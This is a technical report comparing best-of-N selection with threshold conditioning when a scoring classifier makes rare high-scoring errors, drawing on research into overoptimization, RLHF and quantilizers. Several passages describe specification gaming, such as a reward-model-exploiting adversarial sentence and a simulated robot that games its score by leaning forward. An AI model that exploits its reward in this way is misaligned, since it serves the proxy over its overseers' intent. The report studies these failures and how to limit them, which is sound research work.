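# Best-of-N selection and threshold conditioning when a scoring classifier makes rare high-scoring errors

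## Scores, high-scoring errors and the two selection rules

Best-of-N selection and threshold conditioning both use a classifier to improve the output of a random generator, often a language model. The generator produces candidates, the classifier gives each one a numerical score, and the selection rule returns a candidate with a high score. People use the score as a proxy for true quality because true quality is slow or expensive to judge, while a score is quick and inexpensive to compute. The score is sometimes wrong, but most errors do little harm because they concern candidates that neither rule would return. The harmful ones are high-scoring errors, which are bad candidates that the classifier scores so highly that either rule may return them.

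The running example is a story generator from *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022). A language model read three sentences of a story and proposed a fourth. The researchers trained a second model on human labels to estimate whether each completion injured a character, and the system rejected completions that looked injurious. Their classifier gave higher scores to more dangerous completions, but this report reverses the scale so that a high score marks a completion as safe. The same definitions apply to a classifier that scores answers for correctness.

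Suppose the generator writes 10,000 completions, 9,000 harmless and 1,000 injurious (the counts are invented). The base distribution is the distribution these completions come from, before any selection.

### The two procedures

Best-of-N draws N independent candidates from the base distribution and returns the one with the highest score. With N = 64, the generator always writes 64 completions and the classifier scores them all.

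Threshold conditioning sets a cutoff and returns a candidate drawn from the base distribution restricted to scores above it. Candidates above the cutoff keep their relative likelihoods, and all others have probability zero. Rejection sampling implements this by drawing candidates until one passes. If one candidate in five passes, this takes five draws on average, though a single run may take one or twenty. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, consider this a practical drawback because the user controls the budget only indirectly and cannot easily run the draws in parallel. Ziegler and colleagues allowed 100 attempts per prompt and counted a run with no accepted candidate as a loss.

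OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* gives "rejection sampling" as another name for best-of-N, but here the term means only drawing candidates until one passes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) analyses an intermediate rule, which draws a fixed number of candidates and submits a random one from those that the verifier (a classifier that judges correctness) accepts. If the verifier accepts none, the attempt fails. This is threshold conditioning on a fixed budget. Unlike best-of-N, it does not favour higher scores among candidates above the cutoff.

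### Quantiles, cutoffs and distance from the base

The score quantile u of a candidate is the share of base candidates that score lower. A completion that outscores 9,900 of 10,000 base candidates has u = 0.99. Quantiles suit best-of-N because the rule depends only on the order of the scores. The winner's quantile falls below u only if all N draws fall below u, which happens with probability u^N, so the winner's quantile has density N·u^(N−1). For N = 64, the winner's median quantile is 0.989, so half of the winners come from above roughly the 99th percentile, as Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Whether or Where?*. About one winner in sixteen comes from the top thousandth.

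For threshold conditioning, the matching quantity is the top fraction, alpha, which is the share of the base distribution that scores above the cutoff. If 2,000 of the 10,000 completions pass the cutoff, alpha is 0.2.

One can set a cutoff as a top fraction of the pool or as a fixed score, but a fixed score can select a different fraction when the pool changes. Ziegler and colleagues used fixed score cutoffs, at which their classifiers accepted about 75% of random snippets but only 40–50% of the completions proposed during rejection sampling. This is presumably in part because prompts with few acceptable completions force more draws, most of which fail. If every completion for a prompt is injurious, a fixed score cutoff may correctly pass none of them, while a top-20% cutoff still passes one in five. Best-of-N likewise always returns a completion.

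KL divergence measures how far selection has moved the output from the base distribution. It is the average, over selected completions, of the natural logarithm of the factor by which selection changed each one's probability, and it is measured in nats. Conditioning on the top 20% makes every surviving completion five times as likely, so the divergence is ln 5, or 1.61 nats. For the top 1%, it is 4.61 nats.

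The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-N is ln N − (N−1)/N, which gives 3.17 nats at N = 64. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that this is only an upper bound. Their example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. At most, best-of-N always returns the higher-scoring output, so the true divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The formula is close when no single output is likely to appear twice among the N draws. KL divergence measures the amount of selection, not the quality of the selected outputs.

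### Error rates, precision and the ROC curve

At a given cutoff, the true positive rate is the share of good candidates that pass, and the false positive rate is the share of bad candidates that pass. Precision is the share of passing candidates that are good. Since rejection sampling returns a passing candidate at random, its accuracy equals the precision. The table shows the invented completions at three cutoffs.

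| Top fraction | Harmless passing | Injurious passing | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision | Average draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% (no selection) | 9,000 | 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 90% | 1 |
| 20% | 1,980 | 20 | 22% | 2% | 99% | 5 |
| 1% | 90 | 10 | 1% | 1% | 90% | 100 |
| 0.1% | 2 | 8 | 0.02% | 0.8% | 20% | 1,000 |

A cutoff at the top 20% removes nearly all injurious completions. Tightening it to the top 1% takes twenty times as many draws and lowers precision to that of the unfiltered generator. At the top 0.1%, four completions in five are injurious. Stricter selection has increased the tail risk, which is the chance that the selected candidate is a high-scoring error. A decline in true quality under stronger selection on the score is called overoptimization.

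A classifier need not behave this way. At a cautious cutoff, the baseline classifier of Ziegler and colleagues accepted 2 of 2,447 injurious test snippets, a false positive rate of about 0.08%, and roughly three quarters of the harmless ones. (They call these errors false negatives because their classifier flags injurious text.) Two errors give only a rough estimate of the rate, and they don't show where in the accepted range such errors tend to score.

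Precision also depends on the generator. If π is the share of good candidates in the base distribution, T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate, precision is πT / (πT + (1−π)F), and the average number of draws is 1 divided by that denominator. If the 20% cutoff from the table keeps its true positive rate of 22% and false positive rate of 2% on a difficult prompt where only 1,000 of 10,000 completions are harmless, it passes 220 harmless completions and 180 harmful ones. Precision falls from 99% to 55%, and the average number of draws rises from 5 to 25.

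An accepted candidate is therefore more likely to be a false positive if it took many attempts to find. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) makes this point about mathematical reasoning, where a model may fail repeatedly before producing an answer the verifier accepts. Human experts rechecked accepted answers and found more false positives among those that had needed more attempts.

The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every cutoff, from the strictest at the bottom left, where nothing passes, to the most lenient at the top right, where everything does. In the invented case, the true positive rate stays near zero until the false positive rate reaches 1%, then rises steeply. If an ROC curve is concave, meaning its slope never increases from left to right, a higher score never means a lower chance of being good. The curve here is not concave near the origin,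 where strict selection takes place.

### What average measures leave out

The area under the ROC curve, or AUC, is the most common summary of a classifier. It equals the chance that a random good candidate outscores a random bad one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose the classifier in the table ranks the other 980 injurious completions below every harmless one. Its AUC is just over 0.98, which most people would call excellent, yet eight of its ten highest-scoring completions are injurious. Those eight barely lower the AUC, because it weights all injurious completions equally and they are only 0.8% of the total. They matter much more to best-of-64, which picks from the top-scoring 1% of completions almost half the time.

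Privacy researchers have found this problem in real classifiers. In *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) studied attacks that guess whether a given example was in a model's training data. One simple attack was right 60% of the time on a balanced set of examples. Among the 1% of examples it scored as most likely to be members, it was right only 48% of the time, which is worse than chance. Its above-chance accuracy came from the lowest-scoring examples, which it identified as non-members without error. They recommend reporting the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate, such as 0.1%, and drawing the ROC curve on logarithmic axes to make the region near the origin visible. *ImpMIA* (2025) reports two attacks with the same AUC, about 0.81, one of which fails at low false positive rates.

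So an average measure can miss unreliable top scores, but that doesn't show how often it does so in practice. Gui and colleagues examined 65 combinations of a task and a reward model (a scorer trained to predict which outputs people prefer, or which are correct) to find where limiting N would help. Plain ranking accuracy predicted this almost as well (AUC 0.972) as a statistic computed from the top scores alone (AUC 0.983). Scorers with unreliable top scores mostly ranked poorly overall. However, only nine of the 130 test cases were positive, so the comparison rests on few failures.

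### Heavy and light tails

Many researchers model the score as true quality plus an error, and study how often the error is extremely large. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) defines a distribution as heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding x, multiplied by e^(tx), grows without limit as x increases, for every positive t. This means the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. Light tails fall at least exponentially fast.

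Tail probabilities differ greatly far from the centre. The chance of a value more than ten scale units above the centre is about 1 in 10^23 for a Gaussian, the ordinary bell curve. It is about 1 in 44,000 for a Laplace distribution, which is still light-tailed because its tail is exactly exponential, and about 1 in 940 for a Student-t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is heavy-tailed. Of the values above ten units, about 1 in 40,000 also exceeds eleven under the Gaussian, compared with 37% under the Laplace and roughly three quarters under the Student-t.

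The tails of the quality and error distributions affect which items a high score selects. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains that when both have Gaussian tails, an extreme sum of quality and error usually includes a fair amount of each. When the tails are heavy, an extreme sum usually comes from only one of them, and if the error has the heavier tail, it comes from the error.

The tail of the errors matters here, but without labels one can observe only the tail of the scores. Heavy-tailed scores may be harmless if true quality varies widely and the errors are small. Kwa and colleagues take light-tailed scores as strong evidence of light-tailed errors, but not proof, because two heavy-tailed parts can in principle add up to a light-tailed sum. They also note that a model with a finite number of possible inputs has bounded scores, which cannot be heavy-tailed in the strict sense, so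 the term can only mean that a heavy-tailed distribution fits well over the range that occurs.

The tail of the score distribution also depends on the units. Probabilities lie between 0 and 1, and converting them to log-odds spreads out the scores near 1. This changes the tail but not the order of the scores, so best-of-N returns the same candidate either way. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) gives correct and incorrect answers separate score distributions instead of splitting scores into quality and error. The outcome then depends on how often incorrect answers reach the highest scores compared with correct ones, and measuring this requires knowing which answers are correct.

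### Four views on which rule to use

Some consider the two rules nearly interchangeable, because best-of-N and a cutoff at about the top 1/N average the same quality curve (the mean true quality at each score quantile) over much the same range. Others prefer a threshold, since it can return good candidates at least as often for the same average number of draws, and a moderate cutoff puts less weight on the very highest scores. Defenders of best-of-N consider it sound because it improves output a good deal for a small KL divergence, and because scorers bad enough to spoil it at practical values of N are rare. A fourth view is that neither rule should use the raw score unaltered, because any rule that relies completely on the highest scores is vulnerable to errors among them.

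## The view that the two rules are nearly interchangeable

People who hold this view treat best-of-N as an easy way to sample from roughly the top 1/N of candidates. They use best-of-10 in place of a cutoff at the top 10%, and best-of-100 in place of a cutoff at the top 1%. If they are right, the choice between the two rules is mostly an engineering decision and has little effect on how often a high-scoring error is selected.

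The view is common in discussions of quantilizers. A quantilizer is an AI system that returns a random output from the best-scoring fraction of a trusted base distribution, so it performs threshold conditioning. *Quantilizers and Generative Models* gives the example of a 0.1-quantilizer, which returns one of the best 10% of outputs. The post then suggests that one can build a quantilizer "naively" by sampling many times from a generative model and returning the top output. It goes on to treat taking more samples and choosing a smaller top fraction as if they were the same.

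Best-of-N is also more convenient. Conditioning on the top 1% requires estimating the cutoff score for each prompt, which takes many scored samples. Best-of-100 doesn't require this estimate.

### A threshold with a random cutoff

As a function of the score quantile u, threshold conditioning has density 1/alpha between 1 − alpha and 1, and zero below. Best-of-N has density N·u^(N−1). With N = 100 and alpha = 1%, both densities equal 100 at u = 1. The threshold density stays at 100 down to the 99th percentile, then drops to zero. The best-of-100 density falls gradually, to 37 at the 99th percentile, 14 at the 98th and less than 1 at the 95th.

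The two distributions look alike, and the rules are also exactly linked. Suppose someone draws N candidates and reveals only the second-highest score. The winner is then a random base candidate with a score above that one.

To see why, take any one of the N candidates and hold the other N − 1 fixed. This candidate wins if it outscores the best of the others, which then becomes the runner-up. Because it was drawn independently of the others, its distribution given that it wins is the base distribution restricted to scores above the runner-up's. The same argument works for every candidate, so it holds for whichever one wins.

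This is a known fact about order statistics, the values of a sample sorted by size. Balcıoğlu and Gürerk (2022) state the general version in *On a Notion of Outliers Based on Ratios of Order Statistics*. Given the i-th lowest of n values, the values above it behave like a sorted sample of n − i draws from the original distribution, cut off below at the given value. If the given value is the runner-up, then i = n − 1 and the top value behaves like a single draw from that cut-off distribution. They omit the proof because the result is well known, and they cite textbooks on the conditional structure of order statistics, including David and Nagaraja's *Order Statistics* (2003) and Arnold, Balakrishnan and Nagaraja's *A First Course in Order Statistics* (2008).

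Best-of-N is therefore threshold conditioning at a random cutoff, the runner-up's score. The runner-up's quantile has density N(N−1)·u^(N−2)·(1−u), which is the Beta(N−1, 2) distribution, because there are N choices for the winner and N − 1 for the runner-up, the other N − 2 candidates must fall below u, and the winner must land above it. As a check, conditioning on a threshold at quantile v gives the selected candidate's quantile a density of 1/(1−v) above v, and averaging these densities over the runner-up's distribution gives the best-of-N density, N·u^(N−1).

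The mean of Beta(N−1, 2) is (N−1)/(N+1), so the mean top fraction is 2/(N+1), nearly twice the 1/N in the informal statement of the view. For best-of-64, the mean top fraction is 3.1%, compared with 1.6% for 1/N. The cutoff also varies from run to run. In nine out of ten best-of-64 runs, between 0.6% and 7.2% of the base distribution lies above it.

The fixed cutoff that corresponds to best-of-N depends on what one wants to match. A cutoff at the top 1/N takes N draws on average, the same number as best-of-N. A cutoff at the top 2/(N+1) returns candidates with an average quantile of N/(N+1), the same as best-of-N.

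Drawing a larger batch and returning a random candidate from the top k makes the cutoff less random. By the general version of the lemma, this is threshold conditioning at the score of the candidate ranked k + 1, with a mean top fraction of (k+1)/(N+1). Picking at random from the top ten of 640 candidates gives a mean top fraction of 1.7%. The standard deviation is 30% of the mean, compared with 69% for best-of-64, but the procedure takes ten times as many draws. As the batch grows with k/N held constant, the cutoff converges to a fixed value and the procedure becomes ordinary threshold conditioning.

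The derivation assumes that no two candidates tie, but real classifiers produce ties, for example when they round many scores to the maximum. Iliopoulos and Balakrishnan note in *Conditional independence of blocked ordered data* that ties can break the Markov property of sorted values, on which the usual proof of the lemma relies. The simplest repair is to give every candidate a random number and use it to rank tied candidates. The identity holds again as long as the cutoff can fall within a tied group. If the cutoff has to accept or reject the whole group, some top fractions are unavailable. For example, if 5% of candidates share the maximum score, any cutoff that selects anything must select at least that 5%. Best-of-1,000 with random tie-breaking returns a random member of the same 5%, so the two rules are then the same for practical purposes.

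### The quality curve and the value of each rule

Both rules select completions using only their scores, so their results depend on the quality curve Q(u), the average true quality at score quantile u. In the story example, if a harmless completion counts as 1 and an injurious one as 0, Q(u) is the share of completions at quantile u that are harmless.

The value of a rule is the average true quality of the candidates it returns. For best-of-N this is

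V(N) = ∫ Q(u) · N·u^(N−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1,

and for threshold conditioning it is

T(alpha) = (1/alpha) · ∫ Q(u) du, with u running from 1 − alpha to 1.

The threshold formula averages the height of the curve over the top band. The best-of-N formula, which Gui and colleagues prove, weights the curve by the density of the winner's quantile.

The runner-up identity shows that V(N) is the average of T(alpha) over the distribution of alpha set by the runner-up's score. Best-of-N therefore can never do better than the best fixed cutoff or worse than the worst one. If the quality curve is a straight line, V(N) equals T(2/(N+1)) exactly, because the average of T(alpha) then depends only on the average alpha, which is 2/(N+1).

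Gui and colleagues also calculate the value of one more draw. A new candidate changes the result only if it outscores the current winner, and the gain is then the difference in Q between their quantiles. A rise or fall in Q at u therefore has weight u^N·(1−u), the chance that the current winner lies below u and the new candidate above it. This weight is largest at u = N/(N+1). After 100 draws, another draw helps if Q is still rising around the 99th percentile and does harm if Q is falling there. The shape of Q below the 90th percentile has almost no effect. This is probably the best justification for saying that best-of-N samples from about the top 1/N.

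The same weighting appears in *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?* (Wang and Ying, 2026), which tests whether image generators improved by reinforcement learning keep their lead under best-of-N. Wang and Ying measured only the score, not a separate true quality. On a difficult set of prompts, the original SD3.5-M model averaged 0.180 with a single sample, and a version trained by reinforcement learning averaged 0.235. At best-of-128 the order reversed, with 0.685 for the original and 0.666 for the trained version. The training had raised typical scores and lowered the highest ones. A cutoff at the top 1% would presumably have ranked the models the same way as best-of-128, since it too excludes typical scores.

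If the quality curve settles towards some value as u approaches 1, V(N) and T(alpha) both tend to that value as N grows and alpha shrinks. This is because both rules eventually select almost always from above any given quantile short of 1. For the 0.999 quantile, the chance that the best-of-N winner falls below it is 0.999^N, which is 37% at N = 1,000 and less than 1 in 20,000 at N = 10,000. Threshold conditioning excludes everything below that quantile as soon as alpha is under 0.001. So if bad candidates hold the top ranks, switching rules does not avoid them. The slope of the ROC curve at the origin gives the same limit.

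### One adversarial sentence in a million

An example from an online forum discussion of RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) shows how close the rules can be when a high-scoring error is very rare. RLHF trains a model to produce outputs that a reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for KL divergence from the base distribution. In a comment thread under *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”* (Buck, 2022), Buck argued that training with this penalty doesn't generally cause worse overoptimization problems than best-of-N does. A commenter, LawrenceC, agreed, unless the scores contain huge upward errors.

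LawrenceC imagined a million ordinary sentences with scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, and one adversarial sentence with a score of 100,000. Suppose the generator produces each sentence equally often. Keeping only scores above 99 leaves 10,000 ordinary sentences and the adversarial one, so threshold conditioning returns the adversarial sentence once in 10,001 draws.

Best-of-100 returns the adversarial sentence whenever it is among the 100 draws. The chance of that is just under 1 in 10,000, so the two rules are practically identical here. The size of the error doesn't affect either rule, which would return the adversarial sentence just as often if it scored a trillion as if it scored 101.

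An optimiser with a KL penalty behaves very differently, because its output depends on the size of the score. It maximises the average score minus the KL divergence multiplied by a penalty strength β. The ideal solution multiplies each sentence's base probability by e^(r/β), where r is the sentence's score, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

β has to be about 0.5 to raise the average score of ordinary sentences to 99.5, as the cutoff at 99 does. The adversarial sentence then has a factor of e^200,000, while no ordinary sentence has a factor above e^200, so the optimiser returns the adversarial sentence practically every time. A stronger penalty, with β at about 7,200, reduces the adversarial sentence to half of all outputs, but the ordinary sentences then average only 50.1, compared with 50 without selection. Reducing that share to 1 in 10,000 takes a β of about 21,700, which leaves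 the ordinary sentences at 50.04. No value of β gives both good ordinary sentences and a low risk of the adversarial one. LawrenceC called finding a suitable penalty "very tricky (if not impossible)".

LawrenceC made an exception for errors that clipping removes (replacing every score above a limit with the limit itself). If the limit is 100 and β is 0.5, the adversarial sentence gets no more weight than the best ordinary sentences, and the optimiser returns it about once in 5,000 outputs. This is twice the risk from a threshold that gives the same average score among ordinary sentences, but the two risks are comparable.

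Another commenter, davidad, pointed out that threshold conditioning itself minimizes KL divergence from the base, among distributions whose outputs always exceed the cutoff. So the trouble in this example comes from adding up raw scores rather than from the KL term, because one of those scores is a thousand times larger than any correct score.

Both selection rules look safe in the example because the error is one in a million and the selection is only one in a hundred. Erik Jenner suspected in the same thread that filtering seems safer than RLHF because people almost never filter very strongly. The numbers support this. With a cutoff at 99.99, about 100 ordinary sentences pass, and the adversarial one makes up 1% of the output. Best-of-10,000 also returns it 1% of the time. With a cutoff at 99.9999, only one ordinary sentence passes and the risk is 50%, compared with 63% for best-of-1,000,000.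 The risk grows almost in proportion to the strength of selection under both rules, and the rules differ noticeably only when the selected fraction is about as small as the frequency of the error.

### Winners from below the top 1/N

One objection is that best-of-N often returns a candidate from outside the top 1/N. This happens when all N draws fall outside the top 1/N, which has probability (1 − 1/N)^N. That probability is 35% for N = 10 and 36.6% for N = 100, and it approaches 1/e, or about 37%, as N grows. Best-of-100 therefore does not guarantee that every output comes from the top 1%.

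Runs of best-of-100 fall into three groups, according to how many of the 100 candidates pass a fixed cutoff at the top 1%. In 36.6% of runs none passes, and best-of-100 returns a candidate that the threshold would have rejected. In 37.0% exactly one passes. Iliopoulos and Balakrishnan proved that, given how many values pass a fixed cutoff, those that pass behave like independent draws from the distribution above it. The same holds for any second quantity paired with each value, such as a candidate's true quality. So when exactly one candidate passes, the winner has the same joint distribution of score and quality as a draw from the threshold rule. In the remaining 26.4% at least two pass, and best-of-100 returns the highest-scoring one, which tends to score higher than a draw from the threshold rule.

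Defenders of the view can reply that best-of-N winners from below the top 1/N are near misses. With N = 100, only 13% of winners fall below the top 2%, 5% below the top 3%, and 0.6% below the top 5%. If candidates at the 98th percentile are about as good as those at the 99th, it makes little difference that some winners come from just below the cutoff. Gui and colleagues make a similar approximation when they write that the result for a budget of N depends "essentially" on the top 1/N of the curve. They also prove that if two quality curves differ only in the top fraction δ, their best-of-N values differ by at most N·δ times the range of possible quality. Changing the curve in the top hundred-thousandth can therefore change the share of best-of-100 winners that are harmless by at most 0.1 percentage points. The same bound holds for a cutoff at the top 1/N, because neither rule makes any candidate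 more than N times as likely as before. Guarantees for quantilizers also rely on this cap.

The reply is convincing when the quality curve is fairly flat across the top-scoring fraction of completions, up to a few multiples of 1/N. The invented completions in the story example show what happens when it isn't. The table assumes that the curve is flat between the cutoffs at the top 20%, 1% and 0.1%, and that the other 980 injurious completions have the lowest scores.

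| N | Harmless share, cutoff at the top 1/N | Harmless share, best-of-N |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99% | 99.2% |
| 100 | 90% | 91.0% |
| 1,000 | 20% | 48.6% |

At N = 5 and N = 100, the rules are within about one percentage point of each other, even though many best-of-N winners come from below the band. At N = 1,000, the band has shrunk to the top 0.1%. The 37% of winners that miss it come from the ranks just below, where 98% of completions are harmless, so the rules differ greatly. This difference has little practical value, because both rules do far worse than the unfiltered generator.

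## The view that a threshold is the better rule

People who prefer a threshold agree that the two rules often return similar candidates, but they think the remaining differences favour the threshold. With a reasonably well-behaved classifier, a threshold is more accurate than best-of-N for the same average number of draws. It also gives the best average score for a given limit on how much selection can multiply a rare harm. It can return nothing when no candidate is good enough, whereas best-of-N always returns something.

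### Accuracy for the same number of draws

Suppose a generator answers a question correctly 10% of the time, and a perfect classifier recognises every correct answer. Rejection sampling takes ten draws on average and always ends with a correct answer. Best-of-10 also takes ten draws, but it returns a correct answer only 65% of the time, because all ten answers are wrong in the other 35% of runs. Rejection sampling does better because it stops at the first correct answer, whether that takes one draw or thirty.

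Dorner and colleagues proved that a threshold is also at least as accurate when the classifier is imperfect, provided its ROC curve is concave. Their proof covers a single question whose answers are either right or wrong. As before, π is the share of correct answers in the base distribution, and T and F are the true and false positive rates at the cutoff. Rejection sampling takes C = 1 / (πT + (1−π)F) draws on average, and its accuracy is C·π·T. A stricter cutoff raises C and lowers T, so accuracy improves only if C grows by a larger factor than T shrinks.

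For best-of-N, one can calculate the chance that a wrong answer wins. Let ψ(F) be the chance that a random answer falls below the cutoff with false positive rate F:

ψ(F) = (1−π)(1−F) + π(1−T(F)).

Take any one of the N answers. It is wrong with probability 1 − π. If it is wrong, the share of wrong answers that outscore it is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and this share is the false positive rate F of a cutoff at its score. It wins if the other N − 1 answers all score lower, which has probability ψ(F)^(N−1). Any of the N answers could be this wrong winner, so the accuracy of best-of-N is

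1 − N(1−π) · ∫ ψ(F)^(N−1) dF, with F running from 0 to 1.

With a perfect classifier this reduces to 1 − (1−π)^N, the chance that at least one of the N answers is correct. Dorner and colleagues give a longer derivation of the formula, adding up the cases with different numbers of correct answers. They credit Adam Scherlis with inspiring them to write these chances as integrals over the ROC curve. In 2021 Scherlis generalised the AUC, which compares one good candidate with one bad one, to comparisons among larger groups.

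The ordinary AUC is enough to predict the accuracy of best-of-2. Going from one draw to two raises accuracy by π(1−π)(2·AUC − 1), whatever the shape of the ROC curve. For larger N the shape matters, and the part near the origin matters more as N grows.

The proof that the threshold wins compares a fixed bar with a variable one. Under best-of-N, an answer has to beat the best of its N − 1 rivals, whose score quantile varies from run to run and averages (N−1)/N. Under rejection sampling with N draws on average, every answer has to beat a fixed cutoff at exactly that quantile. (The runner-up's average quantile is lower, at (N−1)/(N+1), because the runner-up is the best rival of the winner, and an answer is more likely to win when its rivals are weak.)

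Let G(a) be the share of base answers that are wrong and score above quantile a. Rejection sampling has an error rate of N·G((N−1)/N). Best-of-N has an error rate of N times the average of G(a) over the variable bar, whose mean is (N−1)/N. As a rises, G falls at a rate equal to the share of answers at that quantile that are wrong. If the ROC curve is concave, this share never increases with the score, so G is convex. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least its value at the average point. The error rate of best-of-N is therefore at least as high as that of rejection sampling.

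A threshold can substantially reduce errors. Suppose the share of correct answers rises in a straight line from 0 at the lowest score to 1 at the highest. The probability of returning a wrong answer is then 1/(N+1) with best-of-N and 1/(2N) with a cutoff at the top 1/N. For N = 10, these probabilities are 9.1% and 5%. Best-of-5 did slightly better than a cutoff at the top 20% on the invented story completions because they don't meet the concavity condition.

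The advantage disappears as the budget grows, because both rules approach the same accuracy. If s is the slope of the ROC curve at the origin, that limit is

sπ / (sπ + 1 − π).

The slope is the ratio of the true positive rate to the false positive rate at very strict cutoffs. With a slope of s = 99, the limit is 99% on a question the generator answers correctly half the time, 92% if it is right one time in ten, and 50% if it is right one time in a hundred. The limit is 100% only if the slope is infinite, which requires wrong answers to become vanishingly rare at the highest scores, as in the straight-line example. The slope cannot be inferred from results at small budgets, so neither can the limit.

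The limit also applies to some trained models. Dorner and colleagues show that if reinforcement learning gives a reward of 1 for passing the cutoff and 0 for failing, its ideal solution approaches threshold conditioning as the KL penalty weakens. This reward doesn't favor the adversarial sentence with a score of 100,000, because every passing score earns the same reward, but it has the same false positives as the cutoff.

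### Tests on mathematics problems

Dorner and colleagues tested the theory on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and MATH500, a set of 500 harder ones. Language models from the Qwen3 and Llama families wrote the answers, and models from the same families served as verifiers. Each verifier reasoned about an answer and then rated it from 0 to 10. The researchers usually averaged five ratings to get a finer-grained score.

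For a few individual questions, the researchers collected 1,000 scored answers, used them to estimate the ROC curve, and simulated both rules by resampling the same answers. The formulas predicted the accuracy of both rules closely. This is mainly a check on the mathematics, since the predictions and the simulations used the same data. On one GSM8K question, rejection sampling consistently beat best-of-N for the same number of draws, even though the verifier's ROC curve was not quite concave. A small departure from concavity therefore does not necessarily reverse the result.

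The researchers then ran both rules on the full test sets, with answers from Qwen3-1.7B and scores from either Qwen3-4B or the larger Qwen3-32B. Rejection sampling stopped after 25 failed draws, which they counted as a wrong answer. At small budgets it was more accurate than best-of-N on both sets, but best-of-N caught up as its budget grew. The strictest cutoff was the maximum score, so the researchers did not test rejection sampling with more draws than that cutoff needed.

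The theorem compares the rules on one question with the same average number of draws, but these runs apply a single cutoff to a whole test set. The cutoff uses few draws on easy questions and many on hard ones, while best-of-N uses the same number on each. This could help the threshold by saving draws on questions that need only one, or hurt it by wasting draws on questions that the generator almost never gets right. The full-set results combine this effect with the one in the proof.

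### The quantilizer guarantee

The efficiency argument assumes that a higher score never means a lower chance of being good. A second argument for thresholds, from Jessica Taylor's *Quantilizers* (2016), a paper on AI systems that pursue imperfect goals, makes no assumption about the scores. *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Taylor worked, gives the example of a system that has to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash. Some of its highest-scoring plans might cause one. A quantilizer reduces this risk by choosing at random from the top-scoring fraction of a set of plans, such as those a human would be likely to choose.

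A threshold limits how much selection can increase any harm. Let B be any set of bad candidates, with probability P(B) in the base distribution. After conditioning on the top fraction alpha, the probability of B is the share of the base distribution that is both in B and above the cutoff, divided by alpha. That share cannot exceed P(B), so the new probability is at most P(B)/alpha. Similarly, if harm is measured by a nonnegative number, the average harm among passing candidates is at most the base average divided by alpha. This limit is ten times the base average for a 0.1-quantilizer and a hundred times for a 0.01-quantilizer.

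The proof does not depend on how the classifier assigns scores, so the bound holds even if an adversary chose them. Because it covers every possible scoring, the bound is often loose. In the story example, 10% of completions are injurious. A cutoff at the top 20% guarantees that at most 50% of the output is injurious, but the actual figure is 1%. For a cutoff at the top 1%, the bound is above 100%, so it rules nothing out. The guarantee is useful mainly for harms that are much rarer than alpha. If one candidate in a million is catastrophic, a cutoff at the top 1% returns a catastrophic candidate with probability at most 1 in 10,000.

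Best-of-N has a similar guarantee, with N in place of 1/alpha, but a threshold gets a higher average score for the same guarantee. Suppose an operator knows the average harm under the base distribution but not which candidates are harmful. In the worst case, all of the harm comes from the candidate whose probability the selection rule raises by the largest factor. The expected harm is then the base average times that factor.

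If no candidate's probability can be multiplied by more than 1/alpha, the rule with the highest average score applies that full multiplier to candidates from the highest score down, until the probabilities sum to 1. This is threshold conditioning on the top fraction alpha. Best-of-N applies its full multiplier only at the very top of the scores and smaller ones below. Best-of-99, for example, returns candidates with an average quantile of 0.99 and makes some of them up to 99 times as likely. A cutoff at the top 2% has the same average quantile but a largest multiplier of 50, which roughly halves the worst-case increase in a candidate's probability.

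*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's theorems and examines when they fail. It treats true performance as the score plus a hidden part the score omits. The theorems' guarantee requires an upper limit on the hidden part, so the score may miss large harms but not unlimited benefits. Without this limit, the base distribution might look acceptable on average only because huge hidden benefits offset huge hidden harms, and selection could remove the benefits and keep the harms. If hidden harms are also unlimited, only copying the base distribution has a guarantee. If hidden harms are limited but hidden benefits are not, the best guarantee comes from either copying the base distribution or taking the top-scoring action, never from a cutoff in between.

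Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated environments, with human play as the base distribution. In one, the score rewarded a one-legged robot called Hopper for leaning forward, while its true performance depended on how long it kept going and how far it travelled. A reinforcement learning agent trained on the score leaned forward and fell over. A 0.01-quantilizer performed much better than that agent and substantially better than a system that copied all of the human play.

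Quantilizers again beat the reinforcement learning agents in the other two environments, a car that had to climb a hill and a pinball game in which players could exploit a trick with the bumpers, but they did somewhat worse than copying the human play. Of the three environments, the theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball. The experiments therefore support the claim that a threshold is safer than unlimited optimisation, but not that it reliably improves on its base distribution. They are also an imperfect test of the theory, because Carey trained networks to imitate the top-scoring human runs instead of sampling from those runs directly.

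The guarantee weakens when a system selects repeatedly. If a story generator selects each sentence from its top 10%, each choice can make a sentence ten times as likely, so a particular ten-sentence story can become ten billion times as likely. Selecting once from the top 10% of complete stories makes any story at most ten times as likely. MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, and that their behavior depends entirely on the choice of base distribution.

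### Choosing at random from the top of a batch

A threshold rule needs a cutoff score, and its number of draws is unpredictable. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, analyse the batch version described earlier, which avoids both problems. It draws N candidates and returns a random one from the top N/M, rounded up. M determines how selective the rule is, and N determines how closely it follows an exact cutoff at the top 1/M. If N is no larger than M, the rule is ordinary best-of-N.

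This rule comes from maximising the average score minus a penalty on any probability that exceeds M times the base probability. When the penalty is as large as the highest possible score, the best solution is exactly threshold conditioning on the top 1/M. Choosing at random from the top of the batch approximates this solution.

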